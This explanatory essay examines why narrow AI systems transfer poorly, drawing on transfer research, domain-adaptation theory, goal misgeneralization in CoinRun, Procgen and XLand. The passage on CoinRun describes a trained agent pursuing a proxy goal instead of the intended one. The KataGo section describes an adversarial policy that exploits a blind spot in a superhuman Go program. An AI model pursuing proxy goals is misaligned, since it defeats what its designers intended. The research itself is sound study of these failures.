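# Why transfer, analogy and fluid reasoning remain hard for narrow task-specific AI systems

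## Narrow systems, modules and the two claims at issue

In artificial intelligence, a narrow system is one built or trained for a single task or a fixed set of tasks. Narrow systems have beaten the best human players at chess since 1997 and at Go since 2016. A child who knows chess can learn draughts in an afternoon, but a chess program cannot learn it unless somebody rebuilds or retrains the program. Psychologists and computer scientists describe this difference in terms of transfer, analogy, a sense of what is relevant, and fluid reasoning. Whether today's large language models have these abilities, and whether more training by trial and reward would give them any they lack, is a separate and much less settled question.

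DeepMind's program AlphaZero shows the contrast. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero started with no chess knowledge except the rules and played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016, and lost none. The same method produced strong players of shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but the team trained a separate copy for each game, starting each time from random settings.

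The chess player cannot produce even a bad move for a Go position, because the position does not fit its neural network's input and the network's output has no entry for placing a stone. The network takes in an 8×8 board as 119 layers of numbers, which record where each type of piece is in the current position and the previous seven, who may still castle, and so on. It outputs a probability for each of 4,672 possible chess moves. A Go board has 19×19 points, is encoded in 17 layers and allows 362 moves, counting the pass.

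That could be just a mismatch of inputs and outputs, unrelated to what the network has learned. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, removed this obstacle. They trained AlphaZero-style networks that accept boards of any size, and they matched the inputs and outputs of one game to those of another, so that the layer marking a player's own pieces in the old game fed the same layer in the new one. With no further training, the transferred network played the new game against a network that had trained on that game for 20 hours. When the two games were distinct, the transferred network mostly won close to 0% of the time.

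### Narrow system, module, general-purpose model

A module is a component that does one job and uses only its own inputs and knowledge. Stockfish contains a clear case, its endgame tablebase, which stores the best move for every position with six or fewer pieces and for some with seven. Hand it such a position and it returns the move, whatever the rest of the program has computed about the game so far. Narrowness is about which tasks a system does, whereas being a module is about what information a component may draw on. So a narrow system can contain several modules, and a system with a wide range can use them too, as when a language model passes a sum to a calculator. (Some researchers hope to build general ability by connecting many modules, which is a proposal to judge on its own merits.)

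The board, pieces and rules fix a chess program's problem in advance. A human player can also wonder why the opponent has just walked out in a temper, and can later use the scene in a novel. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* calls this domain generality, the capacity to bring arbitrary beliefs to bear on arbitrary new problems. Citing the philosopher Jerry Fodor among others, the paper says the field generally regards this capacity as what makes human-like thought so hard to reproduce.

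A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is one trained on broad data and used for many tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, uses nearly the same definition, distinguishing AI that performs a variety of tasks from AI that specialises in one function or domain. Its predecessor, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), distinguishes the model from the system that developers build around it, and notes that a model that handles only text can still be general-purpose.

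Where the line falls between narrow and general systems is partly a matter of choice. The 2026 edition counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt such models to many related jobs. Someone who cared about writing letters or planning a journey would call it narrow. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* treats generality as a matter of degree. The board-game experiments fit that view. Soemers and colleagues trained one network only on Minishogi, a small version of shogi, and it won 97% of its games when they moved it to the full game. Part of that score probably reflects a weak opponent, since a network completes fewer rounds of training in 20 hours when the board is large. Even so, the network played competently on a board it had never trained on.

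A method can also be far more general than the system it produces. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes the history of game programs as a move from handmade rules for one game to methods that learn their own features in many domains. The essay *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, ranks AlphaGo, AlphaZero's forerunner, above the 1997 chess computer Deep Blue because a variant of AlphaGo's algorithm also mastered chess and Atari video games. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, a chapter of a 2021 study-panel report from Stanford, classes AlphaGo as narrow because the finished player could only play Go. Both are right, since the essay is judging the method and the chapter is judging the finished player. The essay also offers a useful rule of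 thumb, which is to ask how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. By that standard the finished AlphaZero chess player scores very low, since its network stops changing when training stops.

### How each kind of system learns

Supervised learning trains a network on examples that people have labelled. For instance, a programmer gives the network thousands of photographs marked "cat" or "no cat", and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels.

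Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no labels. The system acts, receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The rule by which it chooses its next action is its policy, and one complete attempt is an episode. For AlphaZero an episode is a game, and the reward z arrives only at the end: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. At each position the network puts out a set of move probabilities p, which is the policy, and a number v, which forecasts the result. A search procedure uses both to run 800 simulated lines of play and arrives at improved move probabilities π. Training then changes the weights θ so as to reduce the quantity

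l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows when the forecast differs from the result. The second grows when the policy departs from the moves the search favored. The third, scaled by a constant c, keeps the weights small. The chess-playing system's only feedback from outside the network comes from the rules of chess and the results of games.

Large language models start with pretraining, which produces a base model. A network works through an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict a missing or following word. After "she poured some milk into her", for example, it should give "tea" a higher probability than "bicycle". The text itself contains the answer, so nobody has to label anything. Like AlphaZero, the network has a single objective, but its training material ranges across recipes, proofs, quarrels, computer code and commentary on chess games. Predicting all of it well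 requires learning something useful for many tasks.

Developers then often apply reinforcement learning to the base model. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes out an attempt at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and a program checks it by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. A correct attempt earns a reward, and training makes the word choices that produced it more likely. The RL terms used for games apply here too, with one attempt as the episode, each next word as an action and the language model as the policy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, which includes this stage, and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data.

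### Inside and outside the training distribution

The training distribution is the range of situations that training samples from, together with how often each kind occurs. A test lies inside it if the test cases come from the same range, even if every case is new. Most chess games reach a position that nobody has played before, and AlphaZero handles such positions very well because self-play produced millions like them. A case is out of distribution when it differs from the training examples in a way that training did not cover.

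The differences can look trivial to a person. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, then a leading RL method, on Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They then tested it with the paddle a few pixels higher. A3C averaged 0.6 points per episode from the image alone and 11.1 when the researchers also supplied labels for the objects. Their own system, which learns causes and effects between objects, averaged 41.4. The A3C figures come from the best two of five training runs and vary widely between episodes, but the gap between the two systems is still large. The researchers give no matching score for A3C on the ordinary game, so the size of its drop is unknown.

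Changing a task often makes it harder, so anyone's score might drop. To avoid this problem, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made Atari games easier in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. In their version of Pong, the opponent's paddle freezes while the ball flies towards the player. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, the cars stand still. About 130 people practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. Their average scores were higher on the easier version in 13 of the 15 games, while the trained agents mostly did worse. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. On a wider set of variations, however, its average stayed above the human benchmark even after the drop.

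Researchers know exactly what an Atari agent's training covered, but they mostly do not know this for a language model, because the text is too vast to inspect and developers seldom publish it. *General intelligence disentangled* distinguishes generality, the range of tasks a system can do, from generalisation, how well it performs when conditions differ from those of training. A model could have great generality simply because its training was very broad. The 2026 safety report describes current general-purpose systems as "jagged", excelling on difficult benchmarks while failing some basic tasks and struggling with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. Either weak generalisation or patchy training coverage would produce that pattern, and researchers cannot tell the two apart from a test score alone.

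### The abilities and the claims

Four abilities are in dispute. Transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance at another. Analogy is a mapping between two situations that matches their relations rather than their surface features, as when a teacher explains electric current by comparing it to water in pipes. Relevance judgement is picking out the few things one knows that bear on the matter at hand. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems that one cannot answer from stored knowledge.

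The first claim is that narrow systems lack transfer, analogy and fluid reasoning, however well they do their own task. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* makes a version of this claim, arguing that narrow tools often reach superhuman levels on well-defined tasks but are poorly suited, or entirely unsuited, to settings with little structure where rare and unexpected things happen.

The second claim is that using more computation and more training tasks in reinforcement learning does not yet give general-purpose models these abilities.

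The AI100 panel wrote in 2021 that every state-of-the-art AI application was narrow. If that was so, evidence about narrow systems was evidence about AI in general. This is no longer the case, but the two claims are still easy to confuse. Blüml and colleagues end by disputing the hypothesis that reward is enough for intelligence, and argue that reward alone, without the right built-in biases and evaluations, will not produce agents that truly understand. Their experiments support a more limited conclusion, because each deep-learning agent they tested learned a single game from 200 million frames and had no other experience to draw on. The results are good evidence for the claim about narrow systems. They have almost no bearing on a language model that enters reinforcement learning after pretraining on a large share of what people have written, since a weakness that comes from training on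 only one game need not persist in a system trained on descriptions of thousands. Likewise, a language model's success on an unfamiliar puzzle doesn't show that a narrow system such as AlphaZero could solve one.

The second claim is also harder to test. The word "yet" ties it to a date, so a result from a 2024 model may not hold for 2026 models. The word "supply" makes it a claim about causes. If a model solves unfamiliar problems after reinforcement learning, the ability may have come from pretraining, with reinforcement learning only making the model use it more reliably, or it may depend on the software around the model. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same surrounding software, on tasks unlike those it was rewarded for.

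## What transfer is and what limits it

Measuring transfer also requires a before-and-after comparison. An experimenter tests people on task B, trains half of them on task A, and tests everyone on B again. If the people trained on A improve more than the others, the extra improvement is the transfer from A to B.

Transfer is near when the two tasks are alike. *Does Far Transfer Exist* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) gives the example of someone who knows Samsung phones and can therefore mostly manage an iPhone. Transfer is far when the tasks have little in common. It would be far if learning Latin made a pupil better at mathematics, as schools long assumed it did. Transfer is negative when the earlier learning hurts performance on the new task. A British driver who hires a car in France may turn into the left-hand lane because she has driven on the left for years. In people, this interference usually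 fades with practice.

The distinction between near and far transfer is partly a matter of judgement. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, admit this but think most cases are easy. They would count it as near transfer if practice on the 2-back task, in which people watch a string of letters and respond when one matches the letter two places earlier, improved performance on the 3-back task, and as far transfer if it raised an IQ score.

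### Common elements and the distance between tasks

Around 1900, many educators believed that the mind had general faculties, such as attention and memory, and that any demanding subject would strengthen them. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*, and the experimenters checked whether they also got better at spotting other things in print. In another, people guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. All but one improved more on new areas shaped like the practised rectangles than on areas of other shapes, and some did not improve on the test shapes at all.

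The skill was uneven even within the practised task. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres but 3.1 for areas of 42. With ten guesses at each size, a single gap like that could be chance, but in four of the six sets of results that Thorndike and Woodworth analysed, the gaps were too many and too large for chance to explain.

They concluded that practice on one task improves another only where the two contain identical elements. An element can be a piece of knowledge, such as a remembered rectangle of 49 square centimetres that helps in judging the area of a triangle. It can also be a habit, such as adding a little to every guess because one tends to guess low. On this theory there is no general power of observation to train, and practice helps less when the tasks have less in common.

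The weak point is that nobody has a list of the elements. *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* illustrates the problem. In this trial with 89 children, six training sessions seemed to improve exact calculation but not approximate calculation, and the researchers suggest that transfer depends on how far the trained processes overlap with those a task demands. They may be right, but unless researchers say in advance which processes two tasks share, they could explain the opposite result in the same way.

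Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn*, split the distance of transfer into nine dimensions to make it more precise. Three concern what a person transfers: the kind of skill (a fixed procedure or a general principle), the change in performance being measured (speed, accuracy or a better approach), and the demands on memory (whether the person must remember the skill and notice that it applies, or only carry it out when told to). The other six concern the setting. If a girl learns percentages at school and needs them in a shop, the shop may differ from the lesson in subject matter, place, time elapsed, purpose (saving money instead of passing a test), the company she is in, and whether she works on paper or by ear. She might cope with the change of place the next day but fail a year later. Two studies of "far transfer" may therefore have tested different things,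 and Barnett and Ceci think it misguided to estimate one effect size for all such studies. In their reading of a century of research, the evidence for transfer is substantial under some conditions, but many important conditions remain untested.

### A mathematical limit on transfer

Machine learning has its own account of distance between tasks. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) asked how badly a classifier trained in one domain can do in another. A domain here is a distribution of inputs together with a rule that gives the right label for each input. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on existing users' mail (the source domain) and then applied to a new user's mail (the target domain).

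Call the filter h. It belongs to a class H of possible filters, for instance all those that give each word a weight and add the weights up. Write ε_S(h) for the share of source messages that h labels wrongly and ε_T(h) for the share of target messages. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The source error ε_S(h) is what ordinary training tries to reduce.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much source mail differs from target mail, as far as filters in H can detect. Any two filters in H disagree on some fraction of source mail and some fraction of target mail. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs of filters. Researchers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled messages, but using a limited sample adds another term to the bound. That term shrinks as the sample grows.

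The joint error λ is the source error plus the target error of h\*, the best single filter for both domains. If the new user wants the newsletters that everyone else reports as spam, no single filter suits both domains and λ is large.

Now put in some numbers. The trained filter mislabels 2% of source mail, half the divergence is 0.30, and the best joint filter mislabels 2% of source mail and 3% of target mail, so λ is 0.05. The new user's error rate is then at most

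0.02 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.37

The proof uses the same arithmetic. On source mail, h and h\* are each wrong on 2% of messages, so they disagree on at most 4%. On target mail, their disagreement can be up to 30 percentage points higher, so it is at most 34%. Since h\* is wrong on 3% of target mail, h can be wrong on at most 37%.

This is an upper bound, and the true error rate may be far below it, but it can't be below 3%. By definition, no filter in H has a combined error below 0.05, and h has an error of only 0.02 on source mail, so its error on the new user's mail must be at least 0.03. Any error rate from 3% to 37% is consistent with these figures, and the bound gives no reason to expect one value over another.

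Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell favorable from unfavorable product reviews, using books, DVDs, electronics or kitchenware as the source and clothing as the target. More distant sources led to more errors on clothing, as the theory suggests. But Ben-David and colleagues warn that their calculated curves are not a substitute for the actual error. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above 0.5, the error rate expected from tossing a coin.

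The joint error, λ, is even harder to estimate, because doing so takes labelled examples from the target domain, and anyone with plenty of those could simply train on them. For the reviews, the researchers assumed λ was negligible, since a classifier that counts words of praise and complaint should work for most products. Nobody could assume that about two board games with different rules. The theorem also covers only sorting inputs into two classes, so it can serve as a helpful analogy for a chess program but doesn't prove anything about one.

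A version of negative transfer follows from the same theory. Suppose the new user has started to label messages, and the developer must decide how heavily to weight them against the old mail. In an illustration with values close to those of the review data, the weighting that minimises the bound gives the old domain no weight once there are 3,130 labelled examples from the new one. Past that point, even an unlimited supply of old data does more harm than good, because it pulls the classifier towards the wrong domain.

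Neither common elements nor the bound can explain transfer that runs mainly one way. Two tasks share the same elements whichever one a person learns first, and d(S, T) and λ stay the same when source and target are swapped. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which practice on n-back tasks helped people process sentence structure more than practice on sentence structure helped their working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time). One explanation discussed in the paper is that a demanding task exercises everything an easier one needs, but not the reverse. If so, a theory of transfer has to include what each task demands as well as how much the two overlap.

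### Do people transfer any better?

It would be unfair to fault AI systems for lacking far transfer if people lack it too. Detterman (1993) argued that people do not regularly apply what they learn in one situation to another, and remarked that universities are full of professors trying to make one significant transfer.

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, or seven or eight points on an IQ scale. This doesn't show that chess improves cognitive ability, because clever people may be more likely to take up chess and stay with it. To test whether training itself has an effect, Sala and Gobet combined the results of experiments in which children and young adolescents took chess or music lessons, or practised working-memory tasks. The outcomes included reasoning, mathematics and literacy, and the figures are differences from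 the control groups in standard deviations.

| Training | All studies | Passive control group | Active control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not given | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active one gets a different new activity, so its members also feel the excitement of novelty and may expect to improve. The benefits of music and working-memory training were too small to distinguish from zero when compared with active groups, which suggests that much of the apparent gain came from expectation and novelty. The chess result is less certain because only one study had an active control group. Near transfer held up much better, with working-memory training improving performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations even against active controls.

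Gobet and Sala later pooled 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants, which also covered video games and exercise games. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations before correction. It fell to 0.00 when they kept only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones.

Some researchers dispute the estimate of zero far transfer. In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2022) reanalysed the data from a 2020 music meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet and found a significant effect. They object that the original analysis left out near-transfer results for the music groups but not for the active control groups, though they agree that far transfer is generally rare. *Training Willpower*, a review that counts 16 meta-analyses of cognitive training, reports a significant near-transfer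 effect in ten and a significant far-transfer effect in four. This count is weaker evidence than a pooled estimate because it ignores the size of the studies and of the effects, but it suggests that "none at all" is a bit too strong.

Barnett and Ceci's complaint about single effect sizes also applies here. Gobet and Sala reply that if the type of training mattered, results would differ between types by more than chance, and in their data they do not. This is a good answer for programmes that try to raise general ability through practice, but it doesn't settle what happens when a teacher explains a principle and a student later has to see that it fits a new case, which is closer to the experiments on analogical problem solving. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes some researchers who find transfer almost nowhere and others who find it everywhere. They probably disagree partly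 because they count different things.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, takes the objection further and argues that humans are not general intelligences at all. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything another agent can learn. People fail this test, since software can estimate someone's age from a photograph of the retina and, he argues, no unaided person could learn to. He also quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million or so fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information still arrives, but LeCun is sure the child would never see as well as other people, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. Another example, from the AI researcher François Chollet, is that people are good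 at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest point next.

Yampolskiy is right that human abilities cover only some domains, and that we tend not to notice the others. However, his definition of generality is very strict, and he grants that people are general within the domains open to them. Those domains include draughts, cooking, tax law and many others, while a finished chess program has only one.

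### Transfer and speed of learning

People often learn a new task quickly even when none of their old skills carry over. Suppose a chess player and someone who has never played a board game both take up Go, and each needs 30 games to play sensibly. Knowing chess didn't help, yet both learned Go in a few weekends. Now suppose a neural network needs 100,000 games to reach the same level from random weights, but only 50,000 if it starts with what it learned from chess. That is a lot of transfer, but the network still needs more than a thousand times as many games as either person.

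Transfer and speed of learning are separate quantities, as the invented numbers illustrate. Researchers measure transfer by comparing a learner who has had some earlier training with a similar learner who has not, and speed by counting how much practice a learner needs to reach a given standard. The chess and music experiments measured transfer. An average of 0.00 means that the trained children did no better than the controls, but both groups could still have picked up an unfamiliar kind of puzzle from a minute's explanation.

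In the Atari experiments of Blüml and colleagues, the human players had only minutes of practice, whereas the agents' training came to more than 900 hours of play at 60 frames a second. This comparison of learning speed isn't quite fair, because the people already knew what a ball is, that cars are dangerous and that games have points, while the agents had to work out everything from the screen and the score.

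So fast learning may depend on a very broad kind of transfer that the training experiments could not detect. Children in the control group have spent as many years seeing, talking and playing as children in the chess group, so any benefit from those years cancels out when researchers subtract one group's score from the other's. Evolution may also contribute to fast learning. Chollet, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, writes that people are born with assumptions about themselves, the world and how to learn.

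Thorndike and Woodworth recognized in 1901 that training in one skill might not improve a second skill but might still help someone learn it faster. Their experiments measured only the level of the second skill, so they could not have detected this effect. To detect it, an experimenter has to let people practise the second skill and compare how quickly they improve.

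## Why reward training on one task carries over so little

In reinforcement learning, the reward is the only sign of what the designers want. If two policies earn the same reward in every training episode, the reward gives no basis for choosing between them, even if they would behave very differently outside training.

### Two goals with the same reward

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a video game called CoinRun. The player's character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. During training the coin was always at the far right, against a wall, so running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agent still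 dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Running right was probably easier to learn than heading for the coin. In attempts that happen to reach the coin, most button presses move the character right, so training makes those presses more likely. Pressing "right" works on nearly every screen, whereas heading for the coin requires the network to pick out one small object among many. Once running right collects the coin in almost every level, learning to look for it adds hardly any reward.

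The score alone can hide the problem. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent still got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, mostly because the coin lay in its path. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small advantage may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carry over to the changed levels while its goal does not. To find out what the goal was, they examined the agent's two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that forecasts the reward. Across 950 images, the critic's forecast was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. They then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's forecast peaked just in front of the wall,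 but the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. So the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

A little variety in training can help a lot. Results improved greatly when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later paper from another group, reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, and the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

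Sometimes the training is ambiguous. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training didn't show whether colour or shape mattered, and a person with only that experience would also have to guess. With CoinRun, however, a person would know from other games that players usually collect coins.

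### What training leaves out and what it overwrites

When a feature does not affect the reward, training does not consistently push the weights towards using it, so the network may never learn to represent it or act on it. The network can even neglect a feature that does affect the reward if acting on it adds little reward during training.

The Breakout experiments of Kansky and colleagues include a possible example of this. In one version of the game, hitting a brick gave +1 point for six colours and −1 for two others, with the colours mixed at random. Aiming at a particular colour is difficult in that layout and probably earns little extra. The researchers then put all the good bricks in one half of the screen and all the bad ones in the other, where aiming obviously earns more. The trained A3C agent showed no preference for either half. When given labels for the objects, it averaged 1.55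 points, compared with 5.77 for the researchers' own system, Schema Networks, though both scores varied widely between episodes.

Schema Networks learn local rules of cause and effect rather than a policy. A rule might be that a certain action moves an object from one position to another a moment later. To choose a move, the system starts from a reward it could obtain and works backwards through the rules to the actions that would produce it. If a new version of the game changes only the layout, the system can use the same rules to make a new plan. A3C learns which action suits which screen, and many of those pairings stop being useful when the layout changes.

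The scores fit this explanation. With a wall in the middle of the screen, A3C with object labels averaged 8.0, and Schema Networks averaged 35.2. When the target was a group of bricks that reappeared in a new place after each hit, the averages were 6.9 and 21.4. In a juggling version with three balls and no bricks, they were −17.5 and −0.1. But these games were deterministic, and Schema Networks had to be given a list of objects and their parts. Identifying objects from raw images is a large part of the problem, and the experiment left it out.

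Later training can also destroy earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights. Training on a second task changes those weights to raise the reward on that task, with no penalty for losing the first skill.

One remedy, called Progressive Networks, is to freeze the old network and attach a new copy for each new task, with connections that let the copy use what the old one computes. This preserves the old skill, but the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks, and the old skill may not help with the new task. Kansky and colleagues trained such a network on 100,000 frames of ordinary Breakout and then on the version with the wall, and it still took a long time to learn the new layout.

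### Not knowing which world one is in

The coin problem arises because test levels differ systematically from training levels, which would appear in the domain-adaptation bound as a large distance between source and target. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) found that reinforcement learning has trouble generalizing even when new levels come from the same distribution as the old ones.

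One of their examples is a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right place. In the training zoos the robot can learn every map perfectly, so reading the map is the best policy and ordinary training will find it. But if the robot reads the maps of new zoos correctly only 80% of the time, it would do better there to look through the windows, although that was not the best policy in any training zoo.

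Ghosh and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about which world the agent is in. Call the evidence from the training levels D. Many possible worlds M are consistent with D, each with its own rules and rewards for the levels the agent has not seen, and P(M | D) is the probability that M is the real one. If J_M(π) is the total reward that policy π would earn on average in world M, then its expected reward at test time is

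J(π) = Σ P(M | D) J_M(π)

where the sum runs over all the possible worlds. This holds if the probabilities assigned before training were correct. Ordinary RL training finds a policy that is best on the training levels. The policy with the highest J(π) has to do reasonably well across all the worlds that might turn out to be real, and it may even take actions that are not the best in any one of them.

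A guessing game illustrates the effect. An agent sees a picture of a garment and guesses its name until it is right or has made 100 guesses, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. Suppose that, given the agent's training, a new picture has an 80% chance of being a shirt and a 20% chance of being a coat. A policy that always answers "shirt" loses nothing if the picture is a shirt and 100 points if it is a coat, for an average loss of 20. A policy that tries "shirt" and then "coat" loses 0.2 on average. An agent that can't remember its earlier guesses does best by guessing at random, saying "shirt" two-thirds of the time and "coat" one-third, for an average loss of about 0.8.

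An agent can get a perfect score on the training pictures by always giving the correct answer, so it gains nothing there from having a second guess ready. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on this game with DQN, a standard method. When it got a new picture wrong, it repeated the same wrong answer indefinitely. Versions that guessed at random after a first mistake, or eliminated labels one by one, scored the same in training and did better on new pictures.

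Training on more levels reduces the uncertainty by ruling out more of the possible worlds. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) measured how many training levels agents need to do well on new ones. Their benchmark, Procgen, has 16 simple video games, including CoinRun, and a program generates as many levels of each as researchers want. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new levels of the same game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on the training ones. Larger networks did considerably better when trained on the same number of levels.

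Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as in the older Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most of the games. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Ghosh and colleagues tested a remedy on Procgen. They trained four policies on overlapping samples of 200 levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them into one. On new levels, the combined policy did better than PPO, the standard method they compared it with, in three of four games and about equally well in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of the random policy it started from. The combined policy avoided this, although four policies are a crude approximation of all the possible worlds.

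Transfer depends on how the training levels vary as well as how many there are. The agent in *CoinRun* trained on 100,000 levels, ten times as many as Procgen agents needed, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every one. More such levels would not show whether the reward comes from getting the coin or from reaching the right-hand end. A cautious policy would get the coin first and then continue to the right, which would do well in either case. Ordinary training doesn't favor this policy, because the coin and the end of the level are in the same place during training.

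### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Even a program that has played millions of games can fail when the game's rules and board stay the same. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an opponent through repeated games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent had access to the network's output for any position but could only make legal moves.

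The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, with 4,096 search steps per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo had ten million steps per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer. But the opponent was not a good Go player and lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

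One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the games and learned the trick. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without help from a computer, and he won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost certainly beat anyone.

KataGo's weakness probably comes from its training games. It learned by playing against itself, and if neither side steers towards such rings, the network gets little practice at judging them. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings as the starting point for 0.08% of training games. By May 2023, the original attack had almost stopped working against the newest network. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacking program further, and it won 47% of 400 games against that network at 4,096 steps with a slightly different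 version of the attack. The extra positions had taught KataGo to handle one version of the attack but had not removed the underlying weakness.

This was a search for KataGo's worst case, so it is weak evidence of how well KataGo plays against ordinary opponents. People have blind spots too, and a rival who could replay the same human player millions of times might find one. But a human professional who lost a large ring this way would be wary of rings in the next game, whereas KataGo's network doesn't learn from its losses once training ends.

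### Training on billions of tasks

All the agents discussed so far trained on one game. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, AdA, which trained on many tasks instead. AdA plays in XLand, a three-dimensional world of ramps, cubes, spheres and other objects, where software can generate more than 10^40 tasks. Each task has a goal and may have hidden rules, such as one that makes two objects vanish when they come close together and puts others in their place. The player has to experiment to discover which combinations are useful and which lead to a dead end.

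AdA trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. In each episode it had up to six attempts at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset between attempts, but AdA kept its memory, so it could use the first attempt to find out the rules and the next to apply them. The training software also kept choosing tasks at the edge of what AdA could do, which worked much better than choosing at random.

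According to Ghosh and colleagues, the best policy for an unknown world generally uses what has happened so far in the episode to work out which world it is in. AdA's training rewards this. After training, its weights stay fixed and all further learning happens in its memory.

The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 tasks that it had not trained on, and extra attempts improved its score on more than 80% of them. They also designed 30 new tasks by hand and gave them to both AdA and human players. On most of these tasks, AdA improved at least as fast as the people did from one attempt to the next. The players complained of lag, so the comparison of their scores with AdA's is less reliable than the finding that both improved within a few attempts.

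This is a counterexample to the idea that reward training can only produce a fixed skill. But the new tasks all took place in XLand, with the same controls, physics and formal language for describing goals as the old ones. People could solve some hand-made tasks that AdA could not, including one that involved using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand. AdA's quick learning also came after 100 billion training steps, or more than a century of play at the game's normal speed.

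AdA's networks scored higher on new tasks when they trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks than when they trained on one of 200 million, and the larger network gained more. These tests could not show whether a wide enough pool would eventually produce an agent that could handle tasks outside XLand.

### Starting from a general-purpose model

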